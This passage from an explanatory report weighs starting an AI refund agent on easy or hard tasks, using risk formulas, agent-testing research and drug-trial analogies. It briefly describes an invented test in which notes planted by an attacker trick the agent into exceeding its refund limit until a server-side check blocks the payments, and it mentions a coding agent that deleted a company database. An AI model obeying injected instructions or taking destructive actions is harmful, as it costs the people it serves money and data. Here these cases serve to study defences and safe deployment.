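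These calculations require a reasonable estimate of how likely each loss is, which developers often lack for the worst cases. Srivastava recommends also describing a severe but plausible scenario, without assigning a probability, and asking whether the organisation could withstand it. The scenario should include a single cause that disables several safeguards at once. If two independent checks miss 10% and 20% of failures, 2% of failures will get past both. If the checks share a weakness, such as relying on the same customer database, as many as 10% could get past both.

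### Published models

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of a similar choice at the scale of whole industries. Each industry decides when to adopt a technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries can't abandon it afterwards. If the industries are otherwise alike, the best plan is to adopt the technology first where a disaster would do the least damage, then expand to other industries as time passes without one. This plan ranks settings by stakes, but the model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however little it uses the technology, so society can't learn faster in one setting than in another.

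Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only by using the technology. Suppose, for illustration, that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that there is a 40% chance it also does damage of 3, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so it looks like a bad bet. But if people can stop after discovering damage, full use is worth

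−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.34.

If they can't stop, it is worth −0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.38. Learning from use can therefore justify an early loss if people can reverse the decision. Under the stakes-based view, a hard start must meet the same condition.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. They assume that nobody can scale a technology back down, and that the company controlling it may ignore some of the harm to others. They prove that regulators get the best worst-case guarantee by limiting how fast the technology can grow and adjusting that limit as they learn more. In the refund example, this would restrict how quickly *r* can rise. None of the three economic models compares settings by how often the technology fails.

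The published model closest to the harm-per-discovery formula is by Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. It splits the expected loss from one decision into three parts:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure leads to harm × average size of the harm.

The second part depends on how much freedom the system has. In the paper's invented example, an AI system reviews 1,000 loan applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure causes an average loss of $50,000. If 85% of failures lead to harm because people rarely intervene, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application. If human reviewers reduce the 85% to 15%, the expected loss falls to $225, although the system fails just as often.

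In the harm-per-discovery formula, *h* combines the second and third parts, so the expected loss per task is *p* × *h*. This is 1 cent in the easy setting and 50 cents in the hard one. The hard setting is therefore 50 times worse per task, but only 5.5 times worse per discovery and 1.4 times worse at 100 tasks a day. The per-task measure suits an agent that will complete a fixed number of tasks whatever happens, while the per-discovery measure suits a developer who will stop the agent and repair it when it fails. Most of the case for a hard start disappears if the developer ignores failures or is slow to act on them.

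Srivastava and Sah illustrate the danger of slow action with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. They infer that the software release had about a 98% chance of failing, but this relies on assumed values for the other two parts of the formula, and one disaster cannot establish such a probability. They also assume that a system's freedom does not affect how often it fails, and they leave testing both this assumption and the model to future work.

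Srivastava later extended the model to safeguards that act after a failure. Here *d* is again the chance that people detect a failure, *t* is the chance that they then act in time, and *c* is the chance that acting in time contains it. If contained failures do no harm and the safeguards change nothing else, the remaining share of the original harm is 1 − *dtc*. If the shop holds payments for a day, and employees detect half of the mistakes, act in time on 90% of those and can always cancel the payment, then *h* falls from $100 to $55, and the harm up to the first noticed failure falls from $200 to $110. Better detection now reduces harm in two ways, because people notice a failure sooner and can prevent harm from the failures they notice.

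The paper also uses a refund agent as its example, with invented results. Notes planted by an attacker trick the agent into requesting refunds above its limit in 3 of 20 tests. The developer then adds a check on the payment server, outside the agent's control. The agent is as easy to trick as before, but none of 60 forced attempts results in a payment. The check makes the failure less harmful, so the shop can study each blocked request with little harm done.

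To use any of these formulas, a developer needs measured values for detection and response. Srivastava suggests planting known mistakes among employees' normal work and counting how many they catch, and running drills to see whether they can stop the agent in time. But small tests give only rough estimates. If employees succeed in all ten drills, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate still extends down to 69%.

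## Do hard cases teach and measure better than easy ones?

A developer who accepts the extra harm of a hard setting hopes to learn from it. Hard cases are very useful for finding failures. They help measure the agent's overall failure rate only if the developer corrects for oversampling them. A model trained only on very hard tasks may learn nothing. Most of the evidence comes from tests and training runs, where failures don't harm customers.

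### Finding failures

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing which tasks to test an AI agent on. It used ten public benchmarks, covering work such as repairing software, browsing the web and serving airline customers, each with published results for 12 to 101 agents. Those results recorded which tasks each agent had failed, so the researchers could count the failures in any subset of tasks without rerunning the agents.

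The clearest difference between choosing hard tasks and choosing tasks at random came on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems with results for 13 agents. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each task's description and scored five aspects of its difficulty, such as how hard the fault would be to locate and how much code the agent would have to change. It saw none of the agents' results. Agents failed a median of 53.0 of the 100 tasks with the highest combined scores, compared with 27.4 of 100 tasks chosen at random. On all ten benchmarks, choosing a fifth of the tasks by this method found more failures than choosing a fifth at random.

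The gain was smaller where agents already failed most of the time. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the median agent failed 73% of tasks, the method found 109 failures in 122 tasks, while random selection found 88.6. A developer whose agent fails almost every task can find plenty of failures without choosing tasks carefully.

Hard tasks also cost more to run. On SWE-bench Verified, the 100 tasks judged hardest cost a median of $80 per agent, and 100 random ones cost $45. The hard tasks exposed more failures, so each failure cost about $1.51 to find, compared with $1.64 for the random tasks. Scoring the difficulty of all 500 tasks cost another $8, which would cancel the saving for a team that tested only one agent. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, each failure cost about $2.35 to find with hard tasks and $1.95 with random ones. Choosing hard tasks therefore saves tests more reliably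 than it saves money. This suits a shop that has capped its agent at 50 disputes a day and wants to learn as much as possible from each.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, weighted each failure by its likely consequences, from 1 point for a request that only looks something up to 5 for an irreversible action. A plain count of failures would treat a wrong answer about baggage rules the same as a wrongly cancelled ticket. They replayed 824 recorded trials of an airline service agent on 70 scenarios, 24 of which the agent never failed. Their program picked one trial at a time. It estimated the agent's chance of failing each scenario from the results so far and features such as whether the customer had to pay. It then multiplied that chance by the scenario's weight and ran the scenario with the highest result, with some randomness so that it would also try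 scenarios it had little data on.

In 50 trials, this program found failures worth 215.4 points, compared with 62.2 for running the scenarios in turn. A simpler program that looked for frequent failures and ignored their consequences scored 166.2, so most of the gain came from returning to scenarios that had already failed. But the score counts every repeat, so a scenario that fails ten times adds ten times the points, although the developer may learn about only one fault. The relative advantage also shrank with more trials. By 700 trials the scores were 1,053.6 and 858.0, because few trials were left to choose from.

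Some failures are hidden in cases that look easy. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, on 5,694 safety prompts. When the model answered each prompt five times, 7.50% of its answers were unsafe, and 771 prompts drew at least one unsafe answer. In a separate run with 150 answers per prompt, 7.54% of answers were unsafe, but 1,554 prompts drew at least one. Five answers per prompt were enough to measure the overall rate, but they missed about half of the prompts that could cause a failure.

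The two researchers then tried to predict which prompts with clean records would fail later. They ranked these prompts by wording and meaning, using a model trained on the failures in the five-answer run. In the top tenth, 40.8% later failed, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts with clean records. Ranking prompts only by their similarity to known failures worked almost as well, while picking the longest prompts did worse than chance. With a second model, the ranking was less useful but still beat random choice. A shop whose agent has mishandled one refund split between two cards should therefore test more refunds of that kind, including some that the agent got right the first time.

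### Hunting for faults or sampling typical use

Software engineers were arguing about how to choose tests long before AI agents existed. Frankl and colleagues compared what they call debug testing (hunting for failures) and operational testing (imitating normal use). Most of the industry preferred debug testing. A development method called Cleanroom largely replaced it with operational testing, and one critic, Beizer, objected that this led to false confidence.

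One of their examples shows why finding more failures may not make a program reliable enough. A program has one fault that causes a failure in 1 of 100 runs and five that each cause a failure in 1 of 1,000, so it fails in 1.5% of runs. The developer can run only six tests and wants to reduce the failure rate to 1%, which requires finding either the common fault or all five rare ones.

With operational testing, the developer has a 9% chance of seeing at least one failure and a 5.8% chance of reaching the target. Suppose a debug tester with good instincts about the small faults aims one test at each fault, with a 50% chance of finding each small one and a 1% chance of finding the large one. The tester then has a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure, but only a 4.1% chance of reaching the target. If the tester were certain to find every small fault, the chance of reaching the target would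 rise to 100%. Debug testing can therefore be much better or slightly worse than operational testing, depending on the tester's instincts.

The better method can also change as testing continues. In another example, debug testing does better at first, but operational testing catches up after about 1,300 tests. After 10,000 tests, the average remaining failure rate is 0.07% with operational testing and 0.19% with debug testing, because the debug tester keeps searching where the common faults are already gone. *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (Cotroneo and Pietrantuono) proposes using both methods together, and its simulations suggest that this makes programs more reliable.

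Releasing an agent on hard cases first resembles debug testing, and releasing it on a small random sample of all requests resembles operational testing. Releasing it on easy cases first resembles neither, because it finds few faults and samples only part of the agent's future work.

Frankl and colleagues measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure. By that measure, a rare fault that deletes the customer database would be less important than a common one that misspells names. A team that cares about how much harm a failure does would have to add weights like Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's.

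### Correcting for too many hard cases

In Asgari and colleagues' study, the tasks that exposed the most failures were a poor guide to how often the agents failed overall. On SWE-bench Verified, the median agent failed 27.2% of all 500 tasks but 53% of the 100 judged hardest. Estimating an agent's success rate from those 100 tasks gave a median error of 25.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points for 100 random tasks. A third method sorted tasks into categories, such as which software project they came from, and took one from each category in turn. Its error was 1.8 points on this benchmark, but on a set of programming contest problems it was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice.

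A developer can test many hard cases and still measure the overall rate by reweighting the results to match the target mix. Suppose that 95% of the agent's future tasks are easy and 5% are hard, with the same failure rates as in the harm calculation (1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200). Its overall failure rate will be

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 0.5% = 0.0345%.

Hard tasks contribute 0.025 percentage points of the overall failure rate, so they cause 72% of all failures but make up only 5% of the work. If the developer tests 5,000 tasks of each kind, the agent will fail about 25 or 26 times. That suggests a failure rate of 0.255%, more than seven times the true rate. Measuring the two rates separately, then weighting the easy rate by 95% and the hard rate by 5%, gives the right answer on average.

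The developer can also work out how many hard tasks to test for the most precise estimate. The method, called Neyman allocation, gives each group a share of the tests in proportion to

*W* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *W* is the group's share of future tasks and *p* is its failure rate. The square root measures how much results vary within the group. For easy tasks the product is 0.95 × 0.0100 = 0.0095, and for hard tasks it is 0.05 × 0.0705 = 0.0035. Hard tasks should therefore get about 27% of the tests. The table shows what the developer can expect from 10,000 tests, using reweighted results.

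| Share of tests that are hard | Failures found | Typical error in the overall rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in general use | 3.5 | 0.019 |
| 27% | 14 | 0.013 |
| 50% | 26 | 0.014 |
| 90% | 45 | 0.030 |
| 100% | 50 | No estimate for easy tasks |

When 27% of tests use hard tasks, the developer needs about half as many tests as at 5% to reach the same precision. Raising the share to 50% finds about 80% more failures and makes the estimate only slightly less precise. A developer who wants both to find and to measure failures can therefore make about half the tests hard. Testing only hard tasks finds the most failures but gives no information about the easy tasks, which cause the other 28% of failures.

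The best share of tests to spend on hard tasks changes if the developer wants to estimate average losses instead of the failure rate. If every hard failure caused ten times the loss of an easy one, hard tasks should get about 79% of the tests. High stakes can therefore justify testing many more hard cases, although those tests would also do the most damage in live use.

The developer doesn't know the failure rates and has to estimate them from a small pilot. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Cai and Rafi showing that a small pilot can make the calculated shares less efficient than an even split. In the example above, a pilot with 500 tasks of each kind has an 87% chance of producing at least one failure on hard tasks and none on easy ones. The formula would then give easy tasks no further tests. A simple remedy is to set a minimum number of tests for each group,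 whatever the pilot finds.

Active testing extends the idea to individual cases, choosing each one for what its result is likely to reveal. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used one language model to predict where another would do badly on text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. They tested those cases more often and gave each result less weight to compensate. This typically reduced the error in the estimate of the second model's performance by 25% to 50% compared with choosing cases at random. It worked badly for one model on one set of reviews, which they traced to many wrong labels in the data. Disputed refunds might cause the same problem, because the most surprising cases may be ones where the employee who judged the agent was wrong.

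Reweighting can also make an estimate worse. If a tester samples one kind of case at a hundredth of its usual rate, each result of that kind has to count 100 times, so one unexpected failure can dominate the estimate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that Berrada and colleagues' weighting method did no better than random choice when models had to write out their answers. Liu's team instead had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and drew random questions from every group. With the same number of tests, this lowered the average squared error by up to 28% compared with random choice. On average, it needed 22.9% fewer expert judgements for the same precision.

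Reweighting can't account for tasks missing from the tests, so it could not have fixed the estimate from the 100 hardest software tasks. A shop that mainly tests disputed refunds can avoid this problem by including a few randomly chosen routine refunds.

Changing the mix of tasks is harder if the kinds of task are not clear. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts a worst-case limit on a program's failure rate according to how often each part of its code will run in the new setting. An agent built on a language model has no separate code for routine and disputed refunds, so its developer has to sort requests by content and may sort some wrongly.

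In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimated the rate of a rare failure by first making it common. They studied a model that safety training had made less likely to write a certain kind of insecure code. In 2,000 attempts it typically wrote none, which by the 3/*n* rule rules out only rates above about 1 in 670. The researchers reversed the effect of the training, then pushed further in the same direction until the failure was frequent. From the failures they collected, they calculated how fast the rate was changing and extrapolated back to the safety-trained model. In 37 of 41 cases, their estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. With about 1,000 checked attempts, they could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

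A hard setting cannot easily stand in for an easy one in this way. Reichherzer and colleagues could adjust one model in small steps and follow the same failure throughout. A disputed refund differs from a routine one in more than difficulty, so the agent may fail at it for entirely different reasons. The shop would need evidence of how the two failure rates are related before it could calculate one from the other.

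### Tests at the edge of competence

Cases near the limit of an agent's ability can reveal more than the hardest ones. Suppose a refund agent settles disputes correctly up to some amount between $0 and $1,000 and wrongly above it, and the shop wants to find this limit to within a dollar. The shop first tests a $500 dispute, then one of $750 if the agent succeeds or $250 if it fails. Each test halves the range that could contain the limit, so ten tests narrow it to $1,000/2¹⁰, or about 98 cents. If the shop chose amounts at random, it would need roughly 1,000 tests before the nearest amounts tested above and below the limit were each typically about a dollar from it.

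This is the classic example of active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to get answers for. It uses very few tests at the extremes. A shop that tried only disputes above $900 might see only failures and learn just that the limit was lower. If it tried only disputes below $100, it might see only successes.

Real agents don't switch so neatly from success to failure. Near the limit, the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the shop has to repeat each test several times. Refunds also differ in many ways besides their amount, and each difference makes the limit harder to locate. Testing near the limit is still more informative, because a test that the agent is equally likely to pass or fail yields one bit of information on average, while a test whose result is 98% certain beforehand yields about 0.14 bits.

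Tasks that about half of agents solve are better for comparing agents than for measuring a single agent. Asgari and colleagues adapted a method by Ndzomga that selects such tasks using other agents' results. These tasks help distinguish strong agents from weak ones, which a task that all agents solve, or all fail, cannot do. But on SWE-bench Verified, the method's estimates of an agent's success rate were off by a median of 12.6 points. The method also found fewer failures than random task selection on eight of the ten benchmarks.

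As an agent improves, the tasks at the limit of its ability change, so tests that revealed a lot may become routine within months. Some dangerous failures also occur on tasks far from that limit. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing routine work that a tester looking for the limit of its ability would probably not have tried. A developer who concentrates on borderline cases should therefore also keep some randomly chosen tests.

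### Training on easy and hard tasks

Curriculum learning means training a model on tasks in order of difficulty, usually starting with easy ones. The idea was attractive partly because people often learn this way. The standard reference is a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Results since then have been mixed, including in recent studies of language models.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from starting with easy tasks. The study used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A small Qwen model solved 0.1% of the hard puzzles before training, 18.1% after training on a random mix of difficulties, 31.5% after moving through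 the levels in a fixed order, and 41.0% after shifting gradually from easy to hard.

These gains depended heavily on the schedule. The 41.0% came from the best of three versions of the gradual schedule, and the other two reached 18.9% and 17.1%, about the same as the random mix. On Blocksworld, a test of planning how to restack blocks, models trained in the fixed order solved 5.8% of hard problems, while those trained on the random mix solved more than 20%. Parashar and colleagues explain that a model can forget easy tasks when it moves on to harder ones, or spend so long on easy tasks that it learns shortcuts that fail on harder ones.

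*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, March 2026) found no consistent benefit from presenting training problems in any particular order. The researchers trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic problems and on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Each model received the same amount of training with a random mix, an easy-to-hard order, a hard-to-easy order or another schedule. For example, a Llama model with a billion parameters solved 3% of the longest problems of one arithmetic type before training, 27% after random-order training and 28% after easy-to-hard training. Mordig and colleagues note that they used artificial puzzles and medium-sized models, and that order might still affect how quickly a model learns.

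The two studies may disagree partly because their models started with different abilities. Parashar and colleagues saw their largest gain on Countdown, where the model could solve almost no hard puzzles at first. On a set of school and competition mathematics problems, the model could already solve 17.6% of the hard ones, and it reached 48.7% with the gradual schedule and 46.3% with the random mix. Mordig and colleagues' models could usually solve some of their training problems from the start. An easy start may help most when a model would otherwise have almost no successes to learn from.

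A common training method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows why. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, list it as one of two methods that dominate current practice. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a reward *r*, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training then scores each attempt relative to the others:

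advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training makes the successful answer more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that group unless the reward also covers something else, such as the format of the answer.

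With a 2% chance of success on each attempt, the chance that all eight fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. Very easy tasks have the same problem, because at a 98% success rate all eight attempts succeed about 85% of the time, which also gives no signal. At a 50% success rate, all eight attempts have the same result less than 1% of the time. If the refund agent were trained this way on copies of past requests, with its failure rates of 0.5% on routine refunds and 20% on disputed ones, about 96% of the routine groups would give no signal, compared with 17% of the disputed groups. Disputed refunds are still well within the range where the agent can learn.

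Some methods discard groups in which every attempt has the same result, and others select tasks that the model solves about half the time. The second approach does not always work. In Parashar and colleagues' tests, one such method scored 17.8% on the hard Countdown puzzles, no better than the random mix. They suggest that being halfway competent at one level often does not prepare a model well enough for the next.

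Training on hard tasks alone gave worse results overall. On Blocksworld, a model trained only on hard problems solved none at any level. On Countdown, hard-only training reached the same 18.1% on hard puzzles as training on the random mix, so rare successes were apparently enough for the model to start learning. But the hard-only model solved none of the easiest puzzles, while the model trained on the mix solved 96.1%. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that a model that learns to do hard tasks will also be able to do easy ones.

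The case for using easy tasks alone is not strong either. Despite its title, Yu, Zhang and colleagues' *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) uses 18,000 harder mathematics problems without answers, in addition to 2,000 easier ones with answers supplied by people. The model attempts the harder problems repeatedly and trains on those where its own answers mostly agree, leaving the most uncertain for later rounds. A small model trained this way averaged 40.3% on five mathematics tests, compared with 35.7% for ordinary GRPO training. This suggests that a model may be able to learn from hard cases without people checking every one. However, a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. For example, a refund agent that consistently misread the policy would treat its own mistake as the right answer.

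### From training order to deployment order

These results provide little evidence about where an agent should first work with real people. Eight failed attempts at a task in training waste some computing time, but in deployment the shop gets one attempt at each customer's request and a failure may cost that customer money, so the harm formula matters more for deployment than for training.

Training also usually requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Mathematics problems and block puzzles have one, but two employees may disagree about whether a returned coat is "unused". An agent trained on their conflicting decisions may learn inconsistent rules from the cases that seemed most instructive.

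A deployed agent doesn't necessarily learn from each task. Its developers may change its instructions, repair a tool or retrain it later on saved records. They can also train it on hard cases before release, in simulation or on past disputes, and still give it only routine refunds at first. Or they can train it on easy cases before hard ones, then deploy it first in a hard environment.

Starting with disputed refunds would give developers far more failures to study than starting with routine ones. But the evidence from training favours a mix of easy and hard cases, because training only on hard puzzles left one model unable to solve the easiest ones. A shop would collect records of both if its agent paid routine refunds and only proposed decisions on disputes, provided that employees recorded the right outcome for each.

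## What drug trials show about starting with high-risk or low-risk patients

Unlike training runs and tests on saved cases, drug trials can hurt people, so medical researchers have long had to decide whom to expose first. They start with low-risk people in some trials and high-risk people in others. The first trials of a drug in people usually start with low doses, often in healthy volunteers, to limit harm while researchers still know little about the drug. When researchers later test whether the drug prolongs life, they often start with the patients most likely to die.

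### Raising the dose in steps

In a dose-escalation trial, a few people take a low dose, and others take a higher one only if few of the first group have serious side effects. The most common method for cancer drugs, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, is the 3+3 rule. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces it to a pharmacology course held in Brussels in 1972. The usual version, as *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* describes it, works like this:

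1. Three patients take the dose.
2. If none of them has a serious side effect, three new patients take the next dose up.
3. If one of them does, three more patients take the same dose. The trial moves up only if none of these three has a serious side effect.
4. If two or more patients at the same dose have a serious side effect, the trial stops. The researchers then treat the dose below as the highest that patients can tolerate.

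If a dose causes serious side effects in a share *p* of patients, the chance that the trial moves up is

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³.

The part before the plus sign is the chance that the first three patients are all unharmed. The rest is the chance that exactly one is harmed and the next three are not. A dose toxic to 20% of patients therefore passes with probability 0.512 + 0.384 × 0.512 = 0.71, and one toxic to 50% passes with probability 0.125 + 0.375 × 0.125 = 0.17.

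The rule limits how many patients a bad dose can harm, but passing it is weak evidence that a dose is safe. If three patients take a dose unharmed, we can be 95% confident only that it is toxic to less than 63% of patients. The rule can also stop a trial too early. If a trial tries doses that are toxic to 5%, 10% and 20% of patients in turn, it has a 37% chance of stopping at or before the third dose.

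Researchers accept such weak evidence because they have few patients. Chow, Santana-Davila and colleagues (2017), in *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, planned to test four doses of radioactive iodine, combined with the cancer drug pazopanib, in people with thyroid cancer. The first patient developed an irregular heartbeat and severe fatigue, so the researchers expanded the group at the starting dose to six. After more side effects and slow recruitment, they ended the trial without testing a higher dose. Enrolling those six patients had taken more than two years, while the refund agent could complete the 820 small disputes in its gate in 17 days. Developers of software agents can usually demand much stronger evidence than a 3+3 trial provides.

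A low starting dose can also give patients too little of the drug to help them. Researchers usually choose the starting dose from animal tests, and *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials* advises them to raise it quickly so that fewer patients are undertreated. Similarly, a shop that keeps a capable agent under supervision for too long misses some of the benefit of using it.

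For an agent, the closest equivalent of a dose is its volume cap, payment limit or permissions, which control how much harm it can do however difficult its tasks are. Dose escalation therefore supports starting with low stakes more than it supports starting with easy tasks. Cancer trials, for example, may give low doses to very ill patients.

### The TGN1412 trial

Healthy volunteers are more like an easy setting. TeGenero, a drug company, chose them for the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells and was intended to treat autoimmune diseases and a cancer of the immune system. Attarwala (2010) explains in *TGN1412* that the company expected healthy people to be at less risk than patients, and that no illness or other medicine would complicate the results. Supporters of easy-first release give similar reasons for starting with routine work.

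The dose was also low, at one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. On 13 March 2006, six volunteers in London received it. Within minutes they began having severe reactions as their immune cells released large amounts of inflammatory proteins. All six needed intensive care for organ failure, and some had permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land*, an article on antibody drugs.

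The low dose gave little protection because the results in monkeys did not transfer to people. The researchers had relied on the drug's target being the same in both species, but later reviewers found small differences. Attarwala notes that the monkeys had released low levels of some of the same inflammatory proteins, which should have prompted more caution.

The investigators made the harm worse by treating the volunteers in quick succession. The first was already showing symptoms when the sixth received the drug. Waiting a few hours after the first volunteer would probably have limited the harm to one person. An expert group chaired by Gordon Duff investigated the trial, and its recommendations greatly influenced how researchers ran later first-in-human studies. One change was staggered dosing, in which investigators treat one volunteer and watch for reactions before treating the next.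 In the harm formula, this pause prevents more people from being exposed during the response delay.

Staggering works only if the harm appears during the pause. Attarwala contrasts TGN1412 with fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. In a pilot study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and nobody initially noticed liver damage. In the 13th week of a longer trial, one patient suddenly developed severe liver problems. The investigators took every patient off the drug, but seven more became seriously ill. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants.

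A refund agent can also cause delayed harm. If it pays a thief who is using someone else's account, the shop may not find out until the real customer complains a month later. A 17-day gate would end before that complaint arrived, even if the agent completed all 820 refunds. The shop should therefore wait for the results of the last refunds before it expands the agent's work.

### Choosing patients at high risk

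A trial can show that a drug prevents deaths only if some of the patients die. Researchers often use enrichment, which means choosing patients in whom a drug's effect, if it has one, will be easier to detect. *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), distinguishes prognostic enrichment, which selects patients likely to suffer the event the drug is meant to prevent, from predictive enrichment, which selects patients likely to respond to the drug.

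Prognostic enrichment resembles hard-first release because both look for places where the important events are common. Suppose that a drug halves the death rate. Showing this takes far fewer patients if it cuts deaths from 10% to 5% than if it cuts them from 1% to 0.5%. A standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 10.5 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

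where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the death rates without and with the drug. The 10.5 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold for false positives. The trial needs about 580 patients per group at the higher death rates and about 6,250 at the lower ones.

The two trials would see nearly the same number of deaths, about 87 and 94. A trial with high-risk patients needs fewer people and less time, but the researchers still have to wait for a similar number of deaths. The harm formula gave a comparable result for agents, because the average number of failures before someone notices one doesn't depend on the failure rate.

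Trials of the heart drug enalapril show how many fewer patients a trial can need when it enrolls those at high risk. The first major trial, CONSENSUS, enrolled only patients with the most severe class of heart failure, and 44% of those on placebo died within six months. Enalapril reduced deaths by about 40%, so 253 patients were enough to show that it prolonged life. Two later trials, both called SOLVD, studied less ill patients and then people with no symptoms. Event rates on placebo were about 15% and 5% a year, and the trials needed 2,000 to 4,000 patients. Even then, too few people died early to show an effect on deaths alone, so the researchers also had to count other outcomes.

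Researchers tested statins, which lower cholesterol, in the same order. They began with people who had heart disease and very high cholesterol, then moved to people at lower risk. One of the later trials, JUPITER, enrolled 17,802 people who had normal levels of "bad" cholesterol but other signs of risk. Researchers also had an ethical reason for this order. Once trials had shown that statins helped high-risk patients, researchers could no longer justify giving those patients a placebo, but they could still give one to groups in which nobody knew whether the drug helped.

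Results from trials that use prognostic enrichment may not apply to the people left out. In CONSENSUS, enalapril reduced deaths by 40%, which prevented about 18 deaths per 100 patients. In people with a 5% risk of dying, the same reduction would prevent two deaths per 100. A side effect that killed three in 100 would therefore outweigh the benefit for the lower-risk group, but not for the CONSENSUS patients. Enalapril's relative benefit was also larger in sicker patients, so a 40% reduction could not safely be assumed for healthier ones. The FDA reports that later trials in lower-risk patients have generally confirmed that such drugs work, but often with a smaller effect. In these cases, success in hard settings was a better guide to whether the drug would work in easier ones than to how large its effect would be.

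These trials support hard-first release less than they seem to, because heart failure caused most of the deaths that CONSENSUS counted, and those patients would have been in danger without the trial. A refund agent's failures come from the agent itself, so giving it disputed refunds can cause harm that would not otherwise have happened. Safety trials are a closer parallel, because researchers look for harm from the drug itself in the patients who would show it soonest. For example, the FDA recommends testing new diabetes drugs in patients with a relatively high risk of heart problems, since a trial of reasonable size could not otherwise rule out that a drug adds to that risk.

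Patients who have not responded to existing drugs are another kind of hard case. Suppose an old drug works for 80% of patients and a new one for 90%. The FDA calculates that a trial would need about 600 unselected patients to show this difference. If researchers enrol only people who did not respond to the old drug, and half of them respond to the new one, the trial would need fewer than 40.

The FDA approved clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, for patients whom other drugs had not helped. More than 1% of patients who take it develop a blood disorder that can kill them, so the manufacturer had to show a clear advantage over safer drugs. It tested clozapine on hospital patients who had responded poorly to earlier treatment, including six weeks on a standard drug. On a general measure, 71% of those on clozapine improved, compared with 37% of those on an older drug. A shop could similarly argue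 for using an agent to settle disputes its existing software can't handle, because the benefit may justify a higher risk. That argument would not extend to routine refunds, which the software already handles well.

### Choosing patients likely to respond

Predictive enrichment resembles easy-first release because it starts where success is most likely. If only a quarter of patients can respond to a drug, the average effect in a trial of all patients is a quarter of the effect among responders. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a trial of all patients needs 4² = 16 times as many patients as a trial of responders alone.

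The saving is much smaller if the other patients also benefit. If they get half the effect, the average effect among all patients is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625

of the effect among responders, and the trial has to be only 1/0.625² ≈ 2.6 times as large. Starting with the likeliest successes is therefore most useful when a drug does almost nothing for everyone else.

Trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, was tested in patients chosen because they were likely to respond. It attaches to HER2, a protein that about a quarter of breast cancers produce in excess. In patients with advanced disease whose tumours produced excess HER2, it extended median survival by about five months. The FDA estimates that the gain would have been less than two months among all patients with advanced disease. Because the drug can damage the heart, that smaller gain might not have justified approval. Choosing likely responders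 made the trial smaller and protected patients who had nothing to gain from the drug.

The FDA warns that testing a drug only on patients who are likely to respond overstates how well it works in patients generally. Similarly, measuring an agent's failure rate only on routine refunds understates how often it fails on refunds generally. The FDA's guidance encourages researchers to include some patients who seem unlikely to respond, unless there is already good reason to think the drug can't help them. The evidence from agent tests also favoured sampling both easy and hard tasks.

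The selection also has to be accurate. When a drug's use depends on identifying the right patients, the FDA usually expects doctors to have an approved test for doing so. A shop likewise needs a reliable way to separate routine from disputed refunds before the agent sees them. If one request in ten is disputed and the shop mistakenly sends a tenth of those to the routine queue, disputes make up only about 1% of that queue but raise its failure rate from 0.5% to about 0.7%.

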